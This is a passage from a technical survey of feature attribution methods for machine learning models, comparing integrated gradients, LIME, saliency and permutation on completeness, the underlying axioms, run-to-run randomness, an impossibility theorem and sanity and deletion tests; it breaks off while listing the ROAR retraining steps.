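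A small linear program shows how this can break completeness. Suppose a workshop can make one unit in total, split between two products, and wants to maximise their total value, c1·x1 + c2·x2. The best plan makes only the more valuable product. If the values change from (1, 2) at the baseline to (2, 1) at the input, the best x1 jumps from 0 to 1 halfway, where every mixture of the two products is equally good. Everywhere else, small changes in the values don't affect the best plan, so both IG scores are 0 although x1 has changed by 1.

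The value of the best plan is continuous in c1 and c2. In this program it is the larger of the two, which is 2 at both ends of the line. IG gives scores of 1/2 and −1/2, which correctly add up to 0, the difference between the values at the two ends.

In one of Steinmann and colleagues' own cases, the IG scores also add up to the change in output. The program maximises x1 + 2·x2 subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 10 and 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 10, and the best plan is (0, 10), with a value of 20. Their baseline divides every number in the program by 100, which leaves the plan the same but lowers its value to 0.2. The published IG scores for the plan's value total 19.8 for the constraint limits b and −19.8 for the constraint coefficients A, so these cancel. The objective weight of x2 rises from 0.02 to 2 while the plan keeps 10 units of x2, which contributes 1.98 × 10 = 19.8. The overall total is 19.8, which equals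 the change in value from 0.2 to 20. The claim that IG is incomplete for linear programs is therefore too broad if the output is the plan's value.

The split between the two limits in b is less reliable. Their attributions were 12.5 and 7.3, although Steinmann and colleagues expected them to have a similar influence. At every point on the line, both limits stop the plan at the same place, so the value has a kink there, as max(x1, x2) does where x1 = x2.

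Problems that allow only whole numbers are harder for IG. In one test, Steinmann and colleagues filled a knapsack with the most valuable items it could carry. One item weighed twice the limit, so a small change to its weight could not affect the result, and the true derivative was zero. IG still gave the weight a score of −1.63. The software must have used a substitute for the derivative, and the completeness proof doesn't cover substitutes. Busch and colleagues avoided these problems by applying IG to trained networks, which are continuous, so the table's tick is correct for their experiments.

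### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. In the running example, (5, 1), (3, 3) and (100, −94) all add up to 6. A method that always gave the whole change to the first feature would be complete for every model, including models that ignore that feature.

Completeness also leaves the choice of baseline open. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the IG scores were (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). The output is 0 at both baselines, so the scores must add up to 1 in both cases.

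### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues used further axioms to argue for IG. They took them from economics, where researchers had studied how to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. IG itself matches a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. The main axioms besides completeness are:

- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
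- *Implementation invariance*: two models that always give the same outputs get the same scores, however their programmers wrote them.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

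The Dummy axiom rules out the method that always credits the first feature. Linearity is useful when several models vote on an answer, because the scores for the joint answer are then the weighted sum of the individual models' scores. The voting example comes from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022).

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four of completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. Path methods add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. They also claimed that IG, which uses a straight path, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Later work found gaps in both claims.

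Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, state that the first four axioms also allow weighted averages of several path methods. One such average, the Shapley value, also satisfies symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted this and compared the two methods on min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. IG gives (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller feature all along the straight line, so the output equals x1. The Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2), because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

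According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, even averages of path methods need one more axiom, which they call non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, this axiom forbids negative scores.

The claim about symmetry has a different gap, because the axiom applies only when two features have equal values and so doesn't restrict the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1). A method could take the straight path when the input is (1, 1) but change one feature at a time when it is (2, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule this out by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores the same. Measuring x1 in units twice as large turns (2, 1) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires the straight path. The path must keep its shape when the units change back, so it is straight for (2, 1) too. With this requirement,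 IG is the only method that satisfies symmetry among those that follow a single path on which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value isn't a counterexample because it averages several paths.

Other proofs that IG is unique don't assume a path. One requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is all zeros, the scores be proportional to the features' values, as investors might share a return in proportion to what each put in. For (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1), the output is 27. IG gives (18, 9), which is proportional, but the Shapley value is (17, 10). IG is the only method that meets this requirement together with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and independence from units.

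With a baseline of zeros, IG splits a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. For example, x1¹⁰⁰·x2 equals 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2), and IG gives x1 100/101 of this amount, while the Shapley value splits it equally. IG is the only method that always splits products this way and extends the rule consistently to smooth functions built from them. The rule also gives the scores in the running example without integration. The square contributes 4, all of it to x1, and the product contributes 2, half to each feature, so the scores are (5, 1).

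A third result is that IG is the only method for smooth models that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and a condition on slopes. The condition is that if one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's, its score per unit of change must not be greater either.

How much these results support IG depends on whether the axioms suit the task. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportional shares seem more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and treat the less common axioms as a guide to where IG is preferable. Sarpong and Commey object that each result fixes the type of method and the path in advance. They overstate the point about the path, because most of the results derive the straight line from the axioms. But every result takes the baseline as given, so none of them determines whether the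 attributions for the product x1·x2 should be (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1).

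## Randomness: where it enters and how much it matters

The axioms for IG assume that a method gives one set of scores for a given model, input and baseline, as saliency and IG do. LIME and feature permutation alter inputs at random, so they can give different scores on every run, and both therefore have a tick for randomness in the comparison table. The tick doesn't show how much the scores vary. In the running example with small changes to the input, LIME's scores vary by less than 1% with 100 copies, while single-input permutation with its usual ten copies often gives a feature the wrong sign.

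### Four sources of variation

Researchers use words like "randomness", "stability" and "robustness" for several different things:

- *Random draws in the calculation*: a user runs the method again on the same model and input, and the scores change.
- *Sensitivity to the input*: the input changes slightly, and the scores change a lot.
- *Retraining*: a developer trains the model again from different random starting weights, and the scores for the same input change.
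- *Weight randomisation*: a researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones to test whether the scores change.

Only random draws count as randomness in the table. In a weight randomisation test, the scores should change, since scores that stay the same can't depend on what the model has learned.

Saliency involves no randomness, but it can be very sensitive to the input. For the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the saliency score is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, although the output barely changes. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) cites research that produced pairs of inputs that people can't tell apart and that get the same label but very different explanations.

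Retraining can also change the scores of a deterministic method. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data and the label is three times their value. The models 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 both predict every label perfectly, but saliency gives (2, 1) for the first and (1, 2) for the second. Both attributions are correct because the models differ. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they explained the same cancer diagnosis with two types of model. Both models were more than 90% accurate but relied on different features.

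Definitions of stability sometimes mix these sources. *ABLE* (2025) calls an explanation stable if neither slight noise in the input nor a new seed changes it much. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random draws. If a test changes both at once, we can't tell which one altered the scores. This matters because the remedies differ. More copies reduce the effect of the seed but don't remove the kink in the saturated network.

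### Shuffling a dataset

The randomness in dataset permutation comes from the shuffle. In the four-row example, a single shuffle can give x1 a score from 0 to 20, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5.8. The score is 0 if the shuffle returns the rows to their original order. Scores for x2 range from 0 to 5, so a user who shuffles each feature once has an 11% chance of ranking x2 above x1. Averaging ten shuffles reduces the standard deviation for x1 to 1.8.

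Feature permutation scores vary less from shuffle to shuffle, relative to their average, as the dataset grows. For a linear model that fits the labels perfectly, the standard deviation of a one-shuffle score under squared error is the average score divided by √(n − 1), where n is the number of rows. That is 58% of the average for four rows, 10% for 101 rows and 1% for 10,001 rows.

With many rows, the choice of test data matters more than the shuffle. If the feature's values follow a normal distribution, collecting a new test set of the same size changes the score averaged over shuffles by about 1.4 times as much as a new shuffle changes a one-shuffle score. Extra shuffles don't reduce the variation between test sets, so close agreement between shuffles can make a score look more certain than it is.

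### Altering a single input

In single-input permutation, randomness enters only when the altered copy is drawn, since the swap that follows is deterministic. In the running example, F = x1² + x1·x2 at (2, 1), x1 scores −0.51 if the copy raises it by 0.1 and +0.49 if the copy lowers it by 0.1. The expected score is −0.01, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.5.

Busch and colleagues average ten copies, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.16, 16 times the size of the expected score. If x1 increases in k of the ten copies, the score is 0.49 − 0.1·k. The score equals its expected value of −0.01 only when k is 5, which happens in a quarter of runs, and it is positive in 38% of runs. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 requires about 2,500 copies.

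Smaller changes make this worse. The expected score shrinks with the square of the change, while the noise, which comes from the slope, shrinks only in proportion to the change:

| Size of change h | Expected score of x1 | Standard deviation of one draw | Copies needed for a standard deviation as small as the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.05 | 250,000 |

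Busch and colleagues acknowledge that where the output rises in one direction as much as it falls in the other, any remaining score comes from the random draws. Their method therefore returns mostly noise on a steady slope. It is most reliable at the peaks and valleys it highlights, where the slope is zero and the noise nearly disappears. For f(x) = −x² at x = 0, a change of 0.1 in either direction lowers the output by 0.01, so every draw gives the same score.

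A small modification, trying every change in both directions, would remove most of the noise. The two scores for x1 would then average exactly −0.01, so two copies chosen this way would do better than 2,500 random ones.

### The same draws in LIME

LIME can use the same kind of altered copies with far less noise. In the running example, when LIME fits 100 random copies with an intercept and no penalty, its score for x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.01 around a slope of 5. For permutation, the standard deviation is 0.05 around an expected score of −0.01.

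The difference arises because LIME measures the slope and permutation has to average it away. If x1 changes by δ1 and x2 by δ2, the output changes by

5·δ1 + 2·δ2 + δ1² + δ1·δ2.

The linear model captures the first two terms. The intercept absorbs δ1² because it is 0.01 in every copy. Only the product δ1·δ2, which is 0.01 or −0.01, disturbs the fit. Dividing 0.01 by the size of the changes (0.1) and by the square root of the number of copies (10) gives 0.01.

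LIME's noise comes from whatever a linear model can't match. The model 2·x1 + x2 is linear, so LIME gives exactly (2, 1) from any random sample of copies that determines the weights. On the same model, single-input permutation gives x1 a score of 0.2 or −0.2, depending on the draw.

LIME's linear model has larger errors when the copies are made by hiding features. In the running example, the best linear fit to the four possible copies is off by 0.5 on each. With 100 random copies, both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is 2% of x1's score of 5 and 10% of x2's score of 1.

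A ridge penalty can also add noise. With changes of 0.1, 100 copies and a penalty strength of 1, the scores average about (2.5, 1) instead of the true slopes (5, 2), with standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.13. The changes in x1 and x2 are often slightly correlated across the random copies, and with the penalty, this correlation makes each feature's score depend partly on the other's slope. A user who got 2.46, 2.53 and 2.50 for x1 in three runs might trust the result, although all three scores are about half the true slope.

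### How much LIME varies in practice

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and reported the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed.

To measure agreement, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two runs have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 if the lists contain the same features and 0 if they share none. For the top feature alone, the average index is the share of pairs of runs that name the same feature. The table gives averages over all pairs of 20 runs, for LIME and for S-LIME, their stabilised version:

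| Model and data | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Random forest, average of 50 tumours | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Support-vector machine, one tumour | 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, one tumour | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
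| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

The single tumour explained with the random forest was less stable than the average of 50, so it overstates how unstable LIME usually is. The result for the support-vector machine is more serious, because beyond the top feature LIME's choices agreed no better than random ones would. LIME scored 0.18, whereas two runs that agreed on the top feature and picked the other four at random from the remaining 29 would have an average index of about 0.19.

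The network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements taken in each of 24 hours. LIME treated these as 600 separate features, so its 1,000 perturbed copies were not many more than the weights it had to estimate. Two runs agreed on the most important feature only about a third of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIME on a formula with five features. At the test point, two of the formula's slopes were about 10.9 and 11.3, and two others were 5.2 and 5. LIME's lists varied only where they had to choose between the two features in one of these pairs. Replacing a feature with a nearly equal one misleads a reader very little, but it lowers the Jaccard index as much as replacing an important feature with an irrelevant one.

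Feature selection is another source of instability. Using the linear model x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.7·x3 and 1,000 samples, Zhou and colleagues found that Lasso, the selection procedure LIME often uses, picked x3 before x2 in about 20% of runs. An ordinary linear fit would have recovered all three coefficients exactly in every run.

Results for images depend on the settings and on how researchers measure agreement. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 photographs. With a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as the default, the Jaccard index for the top 20 image regions was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies of each photograph. Two random lists of 20 regions from a photograph with 40 would score about 0.33.

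*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports much better agreement across ten runs on each of 100 images. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs rank the regions identically. LIME scored 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.88 between pairs of runs. But the test covered only the ten regions with the largest average scores, which are probably the easiest to rank consistently. Two variants designed to fill hidden regions with realistic content scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723, so the more realistic content did not make the explanations more repeatable.

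LIME's stability also depends on the model being explained. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested explanations of models that use event records to make predictions about business processes. LIME's stability fell as the records became longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. A stability result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

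### Measuring stability

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of stability across runs, both expressed as percentages. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals for a feature's score overlap, averaged over the features.

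They tried both indices on a credit-risk model with 20 features, trained on data from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on a good payer and reported the seven most important features. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, but another gave a different explanation each time. Calculating the indices took about 10 seconds on a laptop.

Both indices can make explanations look more stable than they are. Two random sets of seven features out of 20 share 35% of their features on average, so a Variables Stability Index of 35 in that case indicates no more agreement than chance. Wide confidence intervals overlap more easily than narrow ones, so noisy scores can have a high Coefficients Stability Index. Visani and colleagues also warn that runs can agree and still all misrepresent the model.

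Recent studies isolate the random draws more carefully. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the model, the image and its division into regions fixed, and measures the average rank correlation between runs that use different altered copies of the image. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset and estimates the whole distribution of every feature's scores. It also includes a method that returns random scores, to show what complete instability looks like.

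*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies how sorting numbers into categories affects explanations. It first measures how much LIME's scores vary when only the random seed changes, using 5,000 perturbed copies of the input per explanation. A difference between two ways of preparing the data is meaningful only if it exceeds this noise floor.

### More copies

The simplest remedy is to use more copies, but the error falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many.

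S-LIME decides how many copies to use by testing each choice of feature. LIME with Lasso adds features one at a time, picking the one most strongly correlated with the linear model's remaining error. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still lead with a new set of copies. If the result is uncertain, it calculates how many copies it needs, generates them and starts again. For example, if the lead is half of what the test requires, S-LIME uses four times as many copies.

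Two equally important features could keep this procedure running forever, so Zhou and colleagues capped the number of copies at 10,000 for the random forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network. Part of S-LIME's advantage in the table therefore comes from the fact that it could use 10 or 100 times as many copies as LIME.

LIME's scores are guaranteed to settle with enough copies of the image. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that, for LIME without a penalty, a sufficient number of copies grows with at least the seventh power of the number of image regions. Doubling the regions therefore multiplies this bound by more than 128. The bound covers the worst case, and a real image may need far fewer copies.

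### Better copies

How a method chooses its copies can matter more than how many it uses. In the running example, the four balanced copies from the earlier comparison of LIME's settings give exactly (5, 2), while 100 random copies leave an error of about 0.01. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses LIME's copies using experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative points to test.

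Tan and colleagues attribute much of LIME's instability to copies that get almost no weight. Their formula gives a copy with k hidden regions the weight exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 0.25, hiding one region lowers the weight to about 10⁻⁷. Random copies hide about half the regions, so in an image with 20 regions such a copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the scores towards zero. Captum's default weights fall too slowly with distance to cause this problem.

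GLIME-Binomial, one of Tan and colleagues' remedies, draws copies with few hidden regions more often instead of giving them more weight, as LIME does. With enough copies it gives the same scores as LIME, and Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

However, their stability result at σ = 0.25 is hard to interpret. According to the published formula, GLIME-Binomial hides each region with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁶), or about one in nine million. More than 99.9% of runs with 400 copies of a 20-region image would contain only unaltered copies. Such runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about the regions. The code may work differently from the formula. At σ = 1, the formula gives each region a 27% chance of being hidden, so results at that width are better evidence for the method.

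Tan and colleagues also claim that LIME needs exponentially more copies than GLIME-Binomial. They compare two theorems, but each gives only a sufficient number of copies, so the comparison doesn't prove that the gap exists. Their experiments do show that GLIME-Binomial converges faster.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) show in *OptiLIME* that widening the kernel also makes repeated runs of LIME agree more, but makes the linear model fit worse. A wider kernel gives more copies a substantial weight, which steadies the result, but the model being explained is less likely to be nearly linear over the larger region. OptiLIME lets the user set the quality of fit and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. On a model that predicted the risk of death from medical records, the researchers asked for a fit that explained 90% of the variation in the model's output.

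A wider kernel makes the scores more precise, but it also changes what they describe. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the ridge penalty as well. A penalty helps with noisy data, but LIME's data contain no noise, because every output comes directly from the model. Tan and colleagues found that dropping the penalty helped only slightly at small kernel widths, where too few copies have enough weight to determine the scores.

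Some versions of LIME avoid sampling. DLIME, by Muhammad Rehman Zafar and Naimul Khan, clusters the training data and fits the linear model to real rows near the input, so it gives the same explanation every time. But Visani and colleagues point out that it may approximate the original model badly where there are few training rows, so the explanation can be wrong in the same way on every run.

### Intervals and seeds

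A method can also report its uncertainty without reducing it. In the running example, LIME without a penalty could report 5 ± 0.02 for x1 after 100 copies, showing that the third digit is unreliable. Dylan Slack and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of LIME, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a set of tools for analysing this kind of uncertainty. The user has to choose a prior, which is an assumption about the scores made before seeing any outputs.

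An interval like this covers only the variation from random sampling. With the ridge penalty, LIME could give about 2.5 ± 0.1 for x1, which excludes the true slope of 5. The interval also doesn't cover the choice between hiding features and changing them slightly, although that choice changes x2's score from 1 to 2.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs and checking published results, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. If a seed happens to produce ten copies, four of which raise x1, single-input permutation gives x1 a score of +0.09, although the expected score is −0.01. Repeating the calculation with that seed won't reveal the error, because the score will be the same. It is safer to try several seeds, report how much the scores vary, and publish the seeds.

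### Adding and removing the draws

Whether a method involves randomness depends on its implementation. When LIME works by hiding features, it needs no random draws if it uses every possible copy of the input once. Ten features have 1,024 copies, which is practical for most models, but each further feature doubles the number. With few features, random sampling can be wasteful because it repeats copies. Four random copies of a two-feature input include all four possibilities only 9% of the time, and 34% of such samples contain fewer than three different copies, too few to determine two weights and an intercept.

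Dataset permutation can also work without random draws, and it doesn't have to try every order. Four rows have only 24 orders, but ten rows have more than three million. Over all the orders, each row receives every value of the shuffled feature equally often, so the average score is the same as if each row received each value once. Computing it this way takes only n² predictions for n rows. In the four-row example, 16 predictions give x1's average score of exactly 10. For 1,000 rows, a million predictions are enough.

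Gradient methods can become random in the same way. In the running example, with 100 noisy copies and a noise level of σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's score for x1 varies by about 0.02 around 5, while plain saliency always gives 5.

IG becomes random if it takes slopes at random points on the path. In the running example, x1's score from a single point is 10·α, where α is the point's position between the baseline and the input. With 50 random points, x1's average score varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total of the scores varies around 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the scores from a single run usually don't satisfy completeness. Taking the slope at the midpoint of the path instead gives x1 a score of exactly 5 without any random draws.

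Random baselines are more common because they avoid relying on one arbitrary reference. Lelièvre and Chen drew 32 baselines from the dataset for their brain-activity study and used 32 steps for each. Their version of IG would get a tick for randomness under the table's definition.

For x1·x2 at (1, 1), suppose the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0) with equal probability. The expected IG scores are then (1/4, 3/4). Averaging over 32 random baselines gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.04. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the scores add up to exactly 1 in every run. Checking the total would therefore not reveal that the split between the features is random. Using every baseline once would remove this randomness, but with 10,000 dataset rows as baselines and 32 steps for each, it would take 320,000 gradient calculations for a single input.

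## Whether these properties predict a good explanation

IG is the only complete method in the comparison table, and it gives the same scores on every run, but these properties don't prove that it is the most trustworthy of the four. A method that always credits the first feature with the whole change in output would have both properties and still be useless. Researchers have used proofs and benchmarks to test whether methods with such properties explain models better.

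### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a user can learn from attribution scores about a model's behaviour near an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a better credit score would raise her chance of approval, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. People already use attribution scores to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

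Three models, each with a single feature, show the difficulty. Each model's output follows straight lines between the points in the table. The input is x = 2, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether a small increase in x would raise the output.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
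| B | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −3 |

When a model has only one feature, every complete method must give that feature a score equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same score, although increasing x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Models A and C behave identically between 1.5 and 2.5, but their scores have opposite signs. A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The model f(x) = (x − 1)² outputs 1 at both 0 and 2, so x gets a score of 0, although the slope at 2 is 2.

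With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the proof needs a second axiom, linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues use a version for models that add up separate functions of single features, as the rent model does. Under this version, each feature must get the score its function would get alone. Completeness then sets that score to the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average over the baselines if there are several. IG and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

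The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope near the input determines their output everywhere else.

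Under these assumptions, there is always a pair of models like A and B, with the same score but different local behaviour. Suppose a user follows a rule that answers "rising" with probability p when the score is 2. The rule is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its worst result on each kind of model, so by their standard no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat random guessing.

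This worst-case result shows that IG's axioms can't guarantee a correct answer about a network's local behaviour. It doesn't show that IG misleads users about most networks, and a user who knows more about the model may still be able to rely on the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of the models. For example, if n is 2, the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, then the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.25a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of the models. But the published statement omits the condition that the baseline values average zero. A single baseline of 0.8 meets the stated conditions, and the signs then differ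 for only about 2% of the models.

Saliency reliably describes how a differentiable model responds to sufficiently small changes in its input, because it uses the model's derivative. Bilodeau and colleagues state this for a whole class of models at once, which requires a limit on how quickly the models' slopes can change. Without that limit, the class can include a model that is flat at the input and rises steeply just beyond it, and saliency gives that model a score of 0.

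### Checking scores against local behaviour

Explanation methods might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained the predictions for 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

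They asked whether the output was higher on average when the feature rose than when it fell, and whether moving the feature changed the output unusually strongly. They predicted "yes" to the first question if the feature's score exceeded a threshold, and "yes" to the second if the score's absolute value exceeded it. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the share of correct "yes" answers against the share of false ones.

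SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but in many other cases they were no better than guessing. On images, all five methods were close to random.

These results count against judging a method by whether it is complete or random. LIME is incomplete and random, yet on some tasks it answered the questions better than IG, which is complete and deterministic. The questions were about local behaviour and, in the first case, direction, so directedness is the more relevant property. IG's results with different baselines support this. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the rescaled tabular data, than with the lowest value of each feature. With the lowest values, IG's signs match the average slopes.

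The image results are weak evidence about LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and gave LIME 100 altered copies of each image, but even the smallest images had 784 pixels. A linear fit can't determine 784 weights from 100 outputs, so the regularization penalty largely determined the scores.

For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs. This can take many runs when there are several features. In one example, they calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether a group of ten features affects the output, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the model's output can change as its inputs change. For a single feature, as in the loan example, a few runs with different credit scores may be enough.

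### When completeness answers the question

The theorem doesn't count against completeness if the user wants to know why the output differs from its value at the baseline. The outputs of models A and B both rise by 2 between the baseline and the input, so a score of 2 is correct for both.

Saliency can fail badly at this task, as it did for the saturated network. IG's scores depend on the baseline, but Sarpong and Commey consider this correct behaviour as long as researchers state which baseline they used and don't present the scores as the only possible ones.

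They describe the impossibility theorem less accurately, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But IG and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's axioms. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from their scores.

Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. When features interact, as in min(x1, x2), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide that total differently, and no further run of the model could show which division is right.

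### Randomising weights and labels

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether an attribution depends on what a model has learned. In the first, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer. In the second, they train the network on shuffled labels. The attribution scores should change substantially in both cases.

Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed both tests. Sarpong and Commey report in their July 2026 survey that saliency and IG pass both, but they don't say whether LIME does. Saliency doesn't satisfy completeness, so a method can pass both tests without it.

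Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, repeated the weight test on eight image datasets. They compared the scores before and after randomisation by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the pixels identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A method failed if the correlation was above 0.2 or below -0.2. Saliency and IG had low correlations on every dataset. XRAI, a method that scores image regions, passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so a pass on one dataset doesn't guarantee a pass on another.

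Later work disputes what the weight test measures. Gevaert and colleagues describe three objections:

- Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result can depend on the task the network was trained for.
- Binder and colleagues (2023) show that after partial randomisation, the parts of a network with strong signals are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. The scores may then have good reason to stay similar. Gevaert and colleagues therefore randomised the whole network.
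- Hedström and colleagues (2023) show that the measures of similarity reach their lowest values for unrelated random scores, so the test may favour noisy methods such as saliency.

The third objection matters for methods with a tick for randomness. A method that returned new random numbers on every run would pass the weight test. LIME's scores can also change between runs on the same network, which lowers the correlation even if the weights have no influence. A fair test of LIME would first measure how much its scores vary on the unchanged network.

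None of these objections challenges the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

### Deleting features

Deletion tests measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model relies on. The researcher removes the highest-scoring features first and records how quickly the output falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred input and add the highest-scoring features first, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

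The rent model shows how a deletion test can favour one kind of score. For the flat of 60 square metres with one balcony, IG with a baseline of zeros ranks floor area first, and setting the area to zero lowers the predicted rent from 770 to 50. Saliency ranks the balcony first, and removing it lowers the rent only to 720. IG does better on this test because both IG and the test compare the flat with zeros. A test that added one unit to each feature would favour saliency, since another balcony adds 50 to the rent and another square metre adds only 12.

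These tests also use only the order of the scores. In the running example, IG gives x2 a score of 1 and saliency gives it 2, but a deletion test gives IG, saliency and LIME the same result because all three rank x1 first.

Another measure, infidelity, does use the size of the scores. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in 2019. It lowers the features by various amounts and multiplies each feature's score by the amount of its change to predict the fall in output. The infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. In the running example, dividing the IG scores by the features' distances from the baseline turns them into rates, (2.5, 1), which are comparable to saliency's (5, 2):

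| Reduction in (x1, x2) | Actual fall in output | Saliency's prediction | IG's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Saliency predicts the effect of the small reduction better, while IG exactly predicts the effect of moving to the baseline, as completeness guarantees. Which method predicts better therefore depends on which changes the researcher chooses.

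Deletion also gives the model unfamiliar inputs, so a fall in the output doesn't prove that the missing pixels mattered. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels to limit this effect. They compared three ways of replacing pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For deletion, the results from using average values and from blurring had a correlation of 0.87. For insertion, the results from using average values and random values had a correlation of only 0.54.

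### Retraining after deletion

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It has four steps:

1. Score the features of every example in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-scoring features with an uninformative value, such as the average.
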